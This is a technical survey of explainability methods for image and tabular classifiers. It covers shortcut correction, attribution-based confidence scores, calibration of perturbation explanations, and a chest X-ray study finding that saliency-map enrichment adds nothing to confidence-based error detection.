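- CFKD alters training pictures until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label.

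The two simpler baselines do not use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures with and without the shortcut in each class. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst.

Four of the five image collections had 800 training pictures each, with eight in the rarest group. The shortcuts were background brightness, a watermark on smiling faces, gender in a test for blond hair, and the colouring of tissue slides from different hospitals. Each collection came in two versions, one with the shortcut tied to both classes and one with it tied mainly to one. The fifth contained ovarian follicles, whose size is naturally correlated with their maturity. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones.

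| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, both classes | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Watermark, both classes | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Gender, both classes | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Slide colour, both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Slide colour, one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
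| Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average of all nine settings | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

CFKD, which adds training pictures, came first in six of the nine settings. This agrees with the clothing benchmark, where changing the pictures also helped more than constraining the map. But the comparison favours CFKD. Its teacher was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, standing in for a human expert, and Bender is one of CFKD's inventors. In most settings DFR had to reuse 32 training pictures, many of which the network already classified perfectly, although DFR's inventors recommend fresh ones.

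RR-ClArC did well on average but was hard to tune. With only two validation images in the rarest groups, settings that looked equally good gave very different results on the test set.

All these methods except CFKD require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used the true labels for the results above, then tried to derive labels from heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis, the technique that had found the strips around aeroplanes. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness and not at all for gender. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8 to 68.8 per cent with the derived labels, which is worse than no correction. In one set of tissue slides, the analysis grouped the pictures by a black bar covering part of a few of them, and it often grouped the blond-hair pictures by background colour. Both may have been real shortcuts, but neither was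 the one the researchers were trying to remove.

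## Confidence scores built from attributions, and attributions of uncertainty

People who use a finished network often can't retrain it or see its training data, but they still have to decide which of its predictions to trust. In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) proposed a confidence score that needs only the trained network. They reasoned that a trustworthy prediction should stay the same when some of the evidence for it is removed, and they used attributions to choose which evidence to remove.

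### Counting how often a prediction survives

The method has four steps:

1. Record the network's prediction and compute an attribution Aⱼ for every feature xⱼ, with a baseline of zero.
2. Turn the attributions into probabilities, P(xⱼ) = |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.
3. Make many copies of the input, setting features to the baseline with these probabilities.
4. Run the network on the copies. The confidence score is the share of copies that keep the original prediction.

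With Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline, dividing the contribution Aⱼ by xⱼ gives the average slope for that feature along the path from the baseline to the input. Jha and colleagues treat this slope as the network's sensitivity to the feature near the input, which is accurate only if nonlinear effects are small. The impossibility theorem for complete attributions gives reason to doubt that. But a poor attribution does limited harm here, because it only affects which features change, and the network's own output then determines whether the prediction stays the same. If the attributions miss the important features, the copies keep most of them and the score comes out too high.

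For example, suppose a network adds up the contributions of three features, each with the value 1, and each copy of the input loses one feature. The logit is the total minus 6, so the network predicts "defective" if the total is above 6. In all three cases below, the total is 10, so the network's ordinary confidence is 98 per cent.

| Contributions | Chance of losing each feature | Totals after the loss | Attribution-based confidence |
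|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 9.5, 9.5 | 0.10 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 5, 7, 8 | 0.50 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 3 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 6.5, 6.5, 7 | 1.00 |

If every feature were equally likely to go, the first case would score 0.67 instead of 0.10. Using the attributions makes the test stricter.

The published algorithm doesn't specify how many features to change in each copy. Its probabilities add up to one, so taken literally it changes about one feature per copy on average, and changing one pixel would rarely alter the classification of a photograph. The paper's example pictures hide the top 0.2 or 4 per cent of the attribution. Users of the method have to choose how many features to change, and their choice can change the score a great deal.

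Jha and colleagues tested the score mainly on inputs unlike the training data. They gave pictures of clothing and printed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits. The score exceeded 0.85 for 70 per cent of the digits, 19 per cent of the clothing and 26 per cent of the letters. When they rotated digits by up to 50 degrees, the score fell along with the accuracy.

They also tested the score on adversarial attacks, which alter an image so that a network misclassifies it. The score was low for most of the attacked images, including ImageNet photographs with a conspicuous patch added. In one example, a patch made the network label a sailing boat "banana". The network went back to the correct label for many copies of the image with the highest-attribution pixels removed, so the score for "banana" was low.

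The score therefore reacts to foreign and manipulated inputs, but these experiments don't show how well it finds ordinary mistakes. A threshold of 0.85 would reject 30 per cent of the digits, although networks usually classify nearly all of them correctly. The paper reports no failure-detection AUROC and no comparison with plain softmax confidence. It compares the score with only one other confidence score, a calibrated version of the network's output, in a graph for the digits rotated by 50 degrees. No independent test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have provided these missing results.

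The missing comparison matters because softmax confidence is hard to beat. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established it as the standard baseline, but warned that the probabilities are misleading in isolation. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets and found that none consistently beat softmax. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that adding explanation quality to confidence brought only marginal gains in earlier work.

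### Where stability and confidence part

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the attribution-based score as a check on whether the prediction is stable near the input. The score overlaps with ordinary confidence because both depend on how far the winning class is ahead. If the contributions in the second row of the example doubled to 10, 6 and 4, none of the losses would change the prediction, and the softmax confidence would rise too.

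The two can differ when the evidence is concentrated in one place, as in the first row. This difference can expose a confident mistake. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018), which measures stability without attributions, shows two images that both have a softmax confidence close to 1. The network's outputs are consistent across transformed versions of the correctly classified image but vary for the misclassified one.

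But concentrated evidence can also support a correct prediction. The Fisher vector model missed the horse in a photograph once the copyright tag was removed, so a stability score would probably have been low even though the original answer was right. The low score would be a useful hint that the model relied on a shortcut, but it would wrongly suggest that the prediction was an error.

The opposite case is a wrong prediction that no small deletion can change. If many training pictures of sheep were labeled "cow", the network might find evidence for "cow" all over a sheep, and removing any one part would not change the prediction. Predictions on unfamiliar inputs can also be stable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says a monitoring system would probably need a separate guard for unfamiliar environments. It adds that the score is a conservative estimate only if the attributions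 are accurate, which someone would have to justify.

### Attacks, and how detectors have held up

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, December 2025) includes a comparison that shows what stability can add to softmax confidence. It tests feature squeezing, which measures stability as the attribution-based score does, but not the attribution-based score itself. Feature squeezing filters the image in several ways and compares the network's outputs with its output for the original image. The table gives the AUROC for two networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a convolutional one (VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT).

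| To be detected | Softmax, VGG16 | Feature squeezing, VGG16 | Softmax, ViT | Feature squeezing, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Basic iterative attack | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Projected gradient attack | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

As configured here, the first two attacks put the wrong class only slightly ahead, so low softmax confidence reveals them. The other two push the network towards a wrong answer with high confidence, and softmax detects them little better than guessing. Stability does much better on those two. For ordinary mistakes, it was slightly worse than softmax, which had the best or joint best AUROC of all the scores in the study. The attribution-based score may well have the same strength and weakness, since it also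 depends on whether an answer stays the same under small changes.

Capelli and colleagues warn that attackers can design attacks to evade this kind of filtering detector. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also manipulate the attributions behind their score, but argue that fooling both the network and the score is harder than fooling the network alone. That is plausible, but the attacks in their experiments targeted only the prediction, so the results provide little evidence about attackers who know about the detector.

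Detectors that learn from examples can also fail on images unlike those examples. One detector in the study by Capelli and colleagues used the vision transformer's internal activations to recognise images from outside the training distribution. Its AUROC on photographs of places was 0.99 when it had learned from such photographs, but 0.03 when it had learned from pictures of house numbers. At 0.03, it ranked almost every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images the wrong way round.

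Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2026), in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, look for another sign of trouble, in the explanation's fidelity, which here means how quickly the top-ranked features recover the model's output. They reveal features in the order of their LIME or SHAP ranking and compute

V = Σₘ [ f(x) − ν(top m features) ]²

where ν is the model's average output when only those m features are known. If the output is 3, and the top one, two and three features give 1, 2.5 and 3, V is 4 + 0.25 + 0, or 4.25. LIME and SHAP use random sampling, so another run may rank the features differently and give another V. The method repeats the explanation many times and uses the spread of V as its measure of uncertainty.

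This is uncertainty about the explanation, not the prediction. The team confirmed that the spread grew when they gave LIME less data or SHAP fewer samples. They did not test whether the spread is larger for wrong predictions, and there is no strong reason to expect that, since a network can be wrong and still have the same explanation every time.

Tang and colleagues tested V on models disguised to hide discrimination. Such a model can discriminate by race or gender on real records but switch to harmless features when a record looks artificial, as the altered copies made by LIME and SHAP often do, so the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination. V varied more for these models. A threshold on this variation detected the disguise in 97 to 98 per cent of records from COMPAS, a collection of criminal justice data, and in 84 to 100 per cent of German credit records. Checking whether the sensitive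 feature was among the top three detected it in at most 71 per cent of COMPAS records and 26 per cent of German credit records.

However, the paper gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the method would be usable in an audit. A detector that flagged every explanation would have a 100 per cent detection rate. Setting the threshold also requires examples of disguised models.

### Which features make a prediction uncertain

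Attribution methods can also explain a model's uncertainty. For example, a model might estimate a house's price mainly from its size, while the model's uncertainty depends mainly on the house's age because old houses vary more. Attributing the price would then highlight size, and attributing the uncertainty would highlight age.

There are two kinds of uncertainty to explain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when identical houses sell for different prices. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it.

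Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, explain the first kind. They give a network that predicts a number a second output, so that it estimates both a mean μ̂ and a variance σ̂². They train it first on the mean alone and then with the loss

L = Σ [ log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)² / σ̂² ]

where y is the true value. The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the first stops the network from claiming a huge variance everywhere. If the squared error is 4, a claimed variance of 1 costs 4.00, a variance of 4 costs 2.39, and a variance of 16 costs 3.02. The cheapest answer is the squared error that the network should expect for such inputs. SHAP, Integrated Gradients or LRP can then explain σ̂² exactly as they would explain any other output.

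In an artificial dataset with 75 features, 70 influenced the mean and five influenced only the noise. The table shows what share of those five ranked in the top five by attribution, averaged over 200 inputs. Random guessing would give an average share of 0.07. InfoSHAP trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors and applies Shapley values to the second model. CLUE searches for a similar input for which the model's uncertainty is lower and scores the differences between the two inputs.

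| Method | Most uncertain inputs | Random inputs | Least uncertain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output with SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance output with Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Variance output with LRP | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CLUE | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The variance output clearly did best, though InfoSHAP may have done worse partly because it used a different type of model. Finding the noise features was harder for single inputs, where SHAP found 70 per cent of them on average, or 85 per cent when the noise followed a simpler rule.

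For images, the team put two handwritten digits on one canvas. The white digit set the mean of the label and the grey digit set the standard deviation of the noise, so with a white 7 and a grey 2, most labels lay between 5 and 9. An attribution of the variance should highlight the grey digit. LRP placed 94 per cent of its relevance there, but Integrated Gradients placed only 38 per cent. The network used separate branches for the mean and the variance, which probably made the task easier than in an ordinary network.

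Results on real data were mixed. Iversen and colleagues perturbed the three features that mattered most for the variance and checked whether σ̂² became a worse guide to the squared errors. It did on an aircraft control dataset, but no method had a noticeable effect on a dataset of 1,599 red wines. The team attributes this to the small amount of data.

The method can suggest why errors are likely to be large for some kinds of input, and whether the uncertainty estimate uses a shortcut. It doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty. If a new scanner produces images unlike any in the training data, the variance output may also be wrong, because it too is a prediction on unfamiliar input.

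### Does added uncertainty appear at the right features?

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (March 2026) proposed a common way to evaluate uncertainty attributions in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They adapted four properties from research on ordinary attributions: correctness, consistency, continuity (similar inputs should get similar explanations) and compactness. They added a fifth, conveyance, which is how reliably uncertainty in an input reaches the attributions of the features responsible.

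Their experiments run the same network many times with random parts switched off, compute an attribution for each run, and use the variance of each feature's scores across runs as that feature's uncertainty. If three runs give two features the scores (2,1), (2,3) and (2,5), the first feature has an uncertainty of 0 and the second has 2.67. If the attributions are complete and the baseline output is fixed, the predictions also have a variance of 2.67, so the second feature accounts for all of it.

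This simple version ignores how the features' scores vary together. Two runs with scores of (2,1) and (0,3) would produce the same prediction, so the prediction would have no uncertainty across them, yet each feature would get an uncertainty of 1.

Schiller and colleagues measure conveyance in two ways. The first makes one feature abnormal and checks whether its uncertainty moves up the ranking:

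relative rank improvement = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

In a wine dataset with 11 features, the researchers set one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average. In images of handwritten digits, they inverted the colours of small patches. The table shows the results when they switched off random units in the network. The second measure compares the attribution with a formula that approximates how switching off random units should affect it, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

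| Attribution method | Rank improvement, wine | Agreement with formula, wine | Rank improvement, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.87 | −0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.92 | −0.34 |
| SHAP (a gradient version for digits) | −0.50 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| LIME | −2.01 | 0.68 | not tested |

LRP and Integrated Gradients did well on the wine data. SHAP and LIME did badly because their own random sampling adds variation that doesn't come from the model's uncertainty. When the team repeated the SHAP calculation for the same wine, the order of the features was practically unrelated to the first one. SHAP nevertheless scored best on a separate measure of continuity, which is one reason the framework uses several measures.

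The negative values on digits seem to mean that the altered patches lost uncertainty, and Schiller and colleagues suspect either poor attributions or an unsuitable measure. The formula also pushes the average down, because a fall in rank subtracts more than the reverse rise adds. A feature that moves from second place to first gains 0.5, while one that moves from first to second loses 1. If 11 features changed places at random, the average would be about −0.65. SHAP's −0.50 on wine is therefore close to what a random reshuffle would give, and a slightly negative value on digits is weak evidence that uncertainty moved away from the altered patches.

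The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated, even for the same method on the same inputs. Schiller and colleagues consider them complementary, since one tests an expectation about the data and the other tests the calculation itself. But only the first addresses what a user would want to know, which is whether the highlighted feature is the abnormal one. An attribution can agree closely with the formula and still highlight the wrong feature. The evaluation covers only two small tasks, with 100 examples in each of five rounds.

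### How poor calibration distorts a map

LIME, SHAP and the attribution-based confidence score all rely on a model's output for inputs with parts missing. If that output is unreliable, so are the attributions and scores computed from it. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) traced part of the problem to poor calibration.

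They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the amount by which the model's average loss falls when S is intact, compared with when everything is altered. For the usual classification loss, they proved that

predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error

The information term measures how much the model's output reveals about the true class when only S is intact. The bias measures how much the output differs from the actual class frequencies when nothing is intact.

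For example, a model with two equally common classes and no baseline bias might be right 75 per cent of the time with only the features in S intact, but always give a confidence of 95 per cent. Subtracting the calibration error of 0.225 from the information of 0.131 gives a predictive power of −0.094. Only the model's overconfidence on incomplete inputs makes S appear harmful, even though S raises accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent.

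Decker and colleagues also derived a bound for single explanations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared gap between the actual attribution and the one from a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 · (largest calibration error) + √(8 log(1/δ))

This bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For 95 per cent certainty the second term alone is 4.9, but the squared gap cannot exceed 4, because Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1. The case for calibration therefore depends on the first theorem and the experiments.

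Their correction, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. With logits of 4 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 98 to 88 per cent without changing which class comes first. ReCalX groups inputs by the share of features altered and learns a separate temperature for each group. The table gives the largest calibration error on ImageNet when black replaces the missing parts.

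| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature, from complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Calibrating on complete images made the vision transformer worse on incomplete ones. A model can therefore be well calibrated in normal use and still give misleading outputs to LIME or SHAP.

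ReCalX also made the explanations more stable under tiny changes to the input. To test the rankings, the team removed the three top-ranked columns from a table of electricity data and retrained the network. The loss rose by 33 per cent with the corrected ranking and by 24 per cent with the original one, which suggests that the corrected ranking is better at finding useful columns. But retraining measures how useful a column is to a new network, which can differ from how much the original network relied on it.

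### Missingness bias

Hiding parts of an input can also push a model towards one particular class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. LIME and SHAP could then attribute the tumour prediction to the healthy tissue under those patches.

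The usual measure of this missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class on altered and on complete inputs:

bias = Σ q · log(q/p)

Here p is a class's share of the predictions on complete inputs and q is its share on altered ones. If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 80 per cent of the altered ones, the bias is 0.19. The measure can miss errors that cancel out, because a model that switches equally many scans in each direction has a bias of zero.

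Temperature scaling can't correct such a skew because it never changes which class ranks first. Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b. It learns the matrix W and the vector b from pairs of complete and altered inputs, with the model's own prediction on the complete input as the target. As with ReCalX, a separate correction for each fraction of features hidden works better than a single correction. Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the whole model. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also better preserved the original prediction on their own after MCal was applied.

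MCal's training target stays "tumour" even when the black patches cover the tumour and "healthy" would be a reasonable output. It may therefore remove some of the drop in the score that an attribution is supposed to measure. Both corrections change the model that the map describes, so a developer who wants to know how the original network behaves on partly hidden scans needs to look at the uncorrected outputs too.

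Missingness bias would also affect the attribution-based confidence score, because that score is computed by setting pixels to black. If black patches push a network towards "healthy", they will often change a correct "tumour" prediction but rarely change a wrong "healthy" one. The score would then assign higher confidence to missed tumours than to detected ones.

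## Heatmaps and errors in chest X-ray classifiers at a new hospital

A hospital that starts using a classifier trained elsewhere seldom has correct labels for its new patients, so it can't count the classifier's mistakes. Developers often display a heatmap beside each prediction, hoping that a doctor will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of the image. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tests a version of this idea that needs no doctor. The team used a computer to score the position of each map's highlighted area, then checked whether the score helps find wrong predictions when the network's confidence is already known.

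### Two networks and three test sites

The team trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on ChestX-ray14, a collection from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on other NIH patients and on two outside collections, CheXpert from Stanford and VinDr-CXR from Hanoi.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
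| X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Source of the labels | Software that read the radiology reports | Consensus of three or five radiologists | Consensus of five radiologists |
| Findings tested | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Share of flags that were wrong, DenseNet | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Share of flags that were wrong, ViT | 66% | 49% | 63% |

Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as pneumonia, counts as one decision, so each network made 303,768 decisions. A network flags a finding as present when its probability p for that finding exceeds a threshold t. The team chose the thresholds using NIH data and kept them for the other hospitals. About half or more of the flags were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

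The measure of confidence is the decision margin:

m = logit(p) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

With a probability of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, the margin is −0.85 − (−1.39), or 0.54. The further the margin is from zero in either direction, the more confident the decision. A second signal, the mirror test, measures how much the probability changes when the X-ray is flipped left to right.

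For the maps, the team defined anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

Software drew a region around the lungs and heart in each X-ray, and on average 96 to 99 per cent of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal lay inside it. E is the share of the attribution inside this region divided by the share of the image that the region covers, so an evenly spread map scores 1. If the region covers half of the image and contains 80 per cent of the attribution, E is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. E is still 1.6 if another hospital leaves more empty space around the body, so that the region covers only 40 per cent of the image and contains 64 per cent of the attribution.

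The team fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. At a new hospital, maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
2. Correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones.
3. Adding enrichment to a confidence score built from the margin and the mirror test improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

A warning system would have been useful, because the networks made different mistakes at each hospital. They still ranked patients well. On the findings that each new site shared with NIH, DenseNet's average AUROC for recognising disease fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The thresholds transferred much worse. DenseNet had detected 42 per cent of the NIH cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs), but it detected only one of Stanford's 121, and the transformer detected none.

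### Where the maps pointed

The study first compared the maps with areas that radiologists had outlined, and counted a hit when a map's highest value fell inside the outline. On 520 findings from Stanford, DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had a hit rate of 0.575 and the transformer's 0.381. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, reached 0.888.

Those human marks come from an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), which compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29 per cent lower than the radiologists'. The comparison favoured the maps because it counted only findings that the networks had detected. The gap was widest for abnormalities that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places.

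The networks recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of the saliency map fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that either the network or the attribution method could cause poor localisation.

A high hit rate can also overstate how well a map locates an abnormality. In the 2026 study, DenseNet's hit rate for enlarged hearts at NIH was 0.964, but the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) measured how much of such a score comes from position alone. Qiu drew a box around the brightest part of each map, then moved a box of the same size to the centre of the image, to a random place, or a fixed distance away. For enlarged hearts, one of these displaced boxes met a lenient overlap standard every time.

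On the seven other findings in the NIH collection, Grad-CAM and the closely related class activation map reliably beat the best displaced box on only two to four. Radiologists' boxes, tested the same way on Stanford images, beat the best displaced box on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the maps' weak results.

Qiu also tried to improve the maps by multiplying them by a second map, which scored how unusual each patch looked compared with the same place in 1,000 other X-rays. The combined maps overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes, but they were the least faithful of the three kinds of map when Qiu covered patches and measured how the classifier's score changed. A developer who selects a map for its overlap with radiologists' marks may therefore get a worse description of the network.

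### Enrichment against confidence

The central test measures how well each score separates correct flags from wrong ones, using failure-detection AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The team combined the signals with a logistic model fitted on half of the NIH test patients. The table shows results for the other half and for the outside hospitals.

| Network and site | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror test | Same, with enrichment | Change |
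|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance everywhere except for DenseNet in Hanoi, and even there it was a weaker signal than the margin. Adding enrichment to the confidence score never produced a useful gain. The confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any of the three sites. This is more informative than a null result from a small study, which might have missed a gain of 0.05.

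The margin is not a very good detector of errors either. When the team kept only the flags with the largest margins, discarding half, the share of wrong flags fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network and site. For DenseNet in Hanoi, it fell from 57 to 42 per cent. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50 per cent, and at NIH this left a slightly higher share of wrong flags than keeping them all.

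These results agree with earlier comparisons of confidence scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that plain softmax confidence was the best overall method in a large benchmark, in line with *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*.

Studies within a single dataset suggest much the same. Ademola and Bodhani (2026) combined explanation quality with the network's confidence to decide which X-rays to pass to a human, and Chapagai and colleagues cite this study for the marginal gains from explanation quality. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that, on brain scans, maps for correctly recognised tumours were centred on the tumour, while maps for wrong predictions tended to scatter or slide off it. Those same scans also had high predictive entropy, meaning that the network spread its probability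 over several diagnoses, so the system already set them aside. A scattered map may therefore be a real sign of error without adding any information beyond the network's confidence.

### Why the detector got worse in Hanoi

At NIH, among flags with the same margin and mirror-test result, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. The logistic model therefore gave enrichment a negative weight, −0.071. This weight lowers the estimated odds that a flag is correct by about 7 per cent when its map is one standard deviation more concentrated than average.

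In Hanoi, DenseNet was more often right when its maps were more concentrated. When the team refitted the model there, the weight was +0.348, which would raise the same odds by about 42 per cent. The detector tuned at NIH was therefore correcting in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP maps of the same network also changed, from uninformative or slightly misleading at NIH to mildly informative in Hanoi, so the change can't be due to Grad-CAM alone.

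Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose a network flags an enlarged heart in 100 X-rays and a vague shadow in another 100. All the heart maps have an enrichment of 1.9 and all the shadow maps 1.3, so enrichment reveals nothing about which heart flags or which shadow flags are wrong. The pooled AUROC can still be far from 0.5:

| | Correct heart flags | Correct shadow flags | Pooled AUROC of enrichment |
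|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Second hospital | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |

The real data seem to show a milder version of this effect. DenseNet flagged infiltration (a hazy shadow in the lung) 195 times in Hanoi, but the radiologists found it in only 58 X-rays, so at least 137 flags were wrong. Maps for infiltration had low enrichment, with a median of 1.33 against 1.94 for enlarged hearts. This combination makes the enrichment score look informative, whether or not it differs between wrong and correct infiltration flags.

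Analyzing each finding separately removes most of the effect, leaving DenseNet with a median AUROC for enrichment of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Among the combinations of finding and site with enough flags, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 for DenseNet and none of 23 for the transformer. The margin beat chance in 14 of 20 and 18 of 23, respectively.

Even with its weight refitted on Hanoi's own labels, which gave it the right direction, enrichment raised the AUROC by only 0.009, and the confidence interval included zero. The mirror test also transferred badly. For DenseNet in Hanoi its AUROC was 0.489, and the confidence score that included it did worse than the margin alone, even without enrichment. So any weak signal tuned at one hospital, whether or not it comes from a heatmap, can do harm at the next, which is a good argument for using the margin by itself.

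### The class score, spread over the image

For DenseNet there is an exact relation between the map and the prediction. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps Aₖ, each a grid with N cells (10 by 10 here). The network averages each feature map over the grid, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ and adds everything up, together with a bias b. The class score is

z = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

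where u runs over the cells. The two sums can change places. Adding up the weighted features within each cell first gives the class activation map:

M(u) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u)

Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

Σᵤ M(u) = N · (z − b)

The cells of the map therefore add up to the class score, apart from a fixed bias and a fixed factor. Grad-CAM produces almost the same map for such a network. The gradient of z with respect to every cell of Aₖ is wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM weights the features in the same proportions as M, then sets negative cells to zero.

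For example, suppose a grid has four cells, the first two covering the chest, and the bias is −1. If M is (7, 3, −2, 0), the cells add up to 8 and the score is 8/4 − 1 = 1. If M is (−2, 0, 7, 3), the score is also 1. Grad-CAM would put all its weight on the chest in the first case, for an enrichment of 2, and none there in the second, for an enrichment of 0.

The map therefore can't provide an independent check on the prediction, because it uses the same features and weights as the score. A strong score will always come with strong evidence somewhere on the map. Enrichment can still add information, because the score doesn't show where that evidence lies. In the data, the enrichment of flags was nearly unrelated to the margin, with all rank correlations within 0.15 of zero. Enrichment did measure something that confidence does not, but it had little to do with whether the flag was right.

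Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive also rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence is usually in the chest too. DenseNet's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3 per cent of its flags fell below 1. Enrichment might have exposed a network that relied on the side markers, as in the COVID-19 shortcut study, but few maps here highlighted mainly areas outside the chest.

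The region is also very coarse. A network that confuses pneumonia with fluid elsewhere in the same lung would still get a high enrichment. A finer comparison is possible when radiologists have marked individual abnormalities. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined Integrated Gradients maps for three networks on X-rays from the Hanoi collection. When a network named the wrong disease, its map often highlighted a real abnormality, more than chance would explain. A doctor who checks only whether the highlighted spot looks diseased would accept the wrong diagnosis in these cases.

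The identity does not apply to the vision transformer, which has no such averaging step. Its Grad-CAM maps were much less specific, and their enrichment scores agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP, so the team relied on those two methods for this network. The LIME and SHAP enrichment scores had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54 at all three sites, so the negative result doesn't depend on the averaging step or on Grad-CAM.

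### Missed findings

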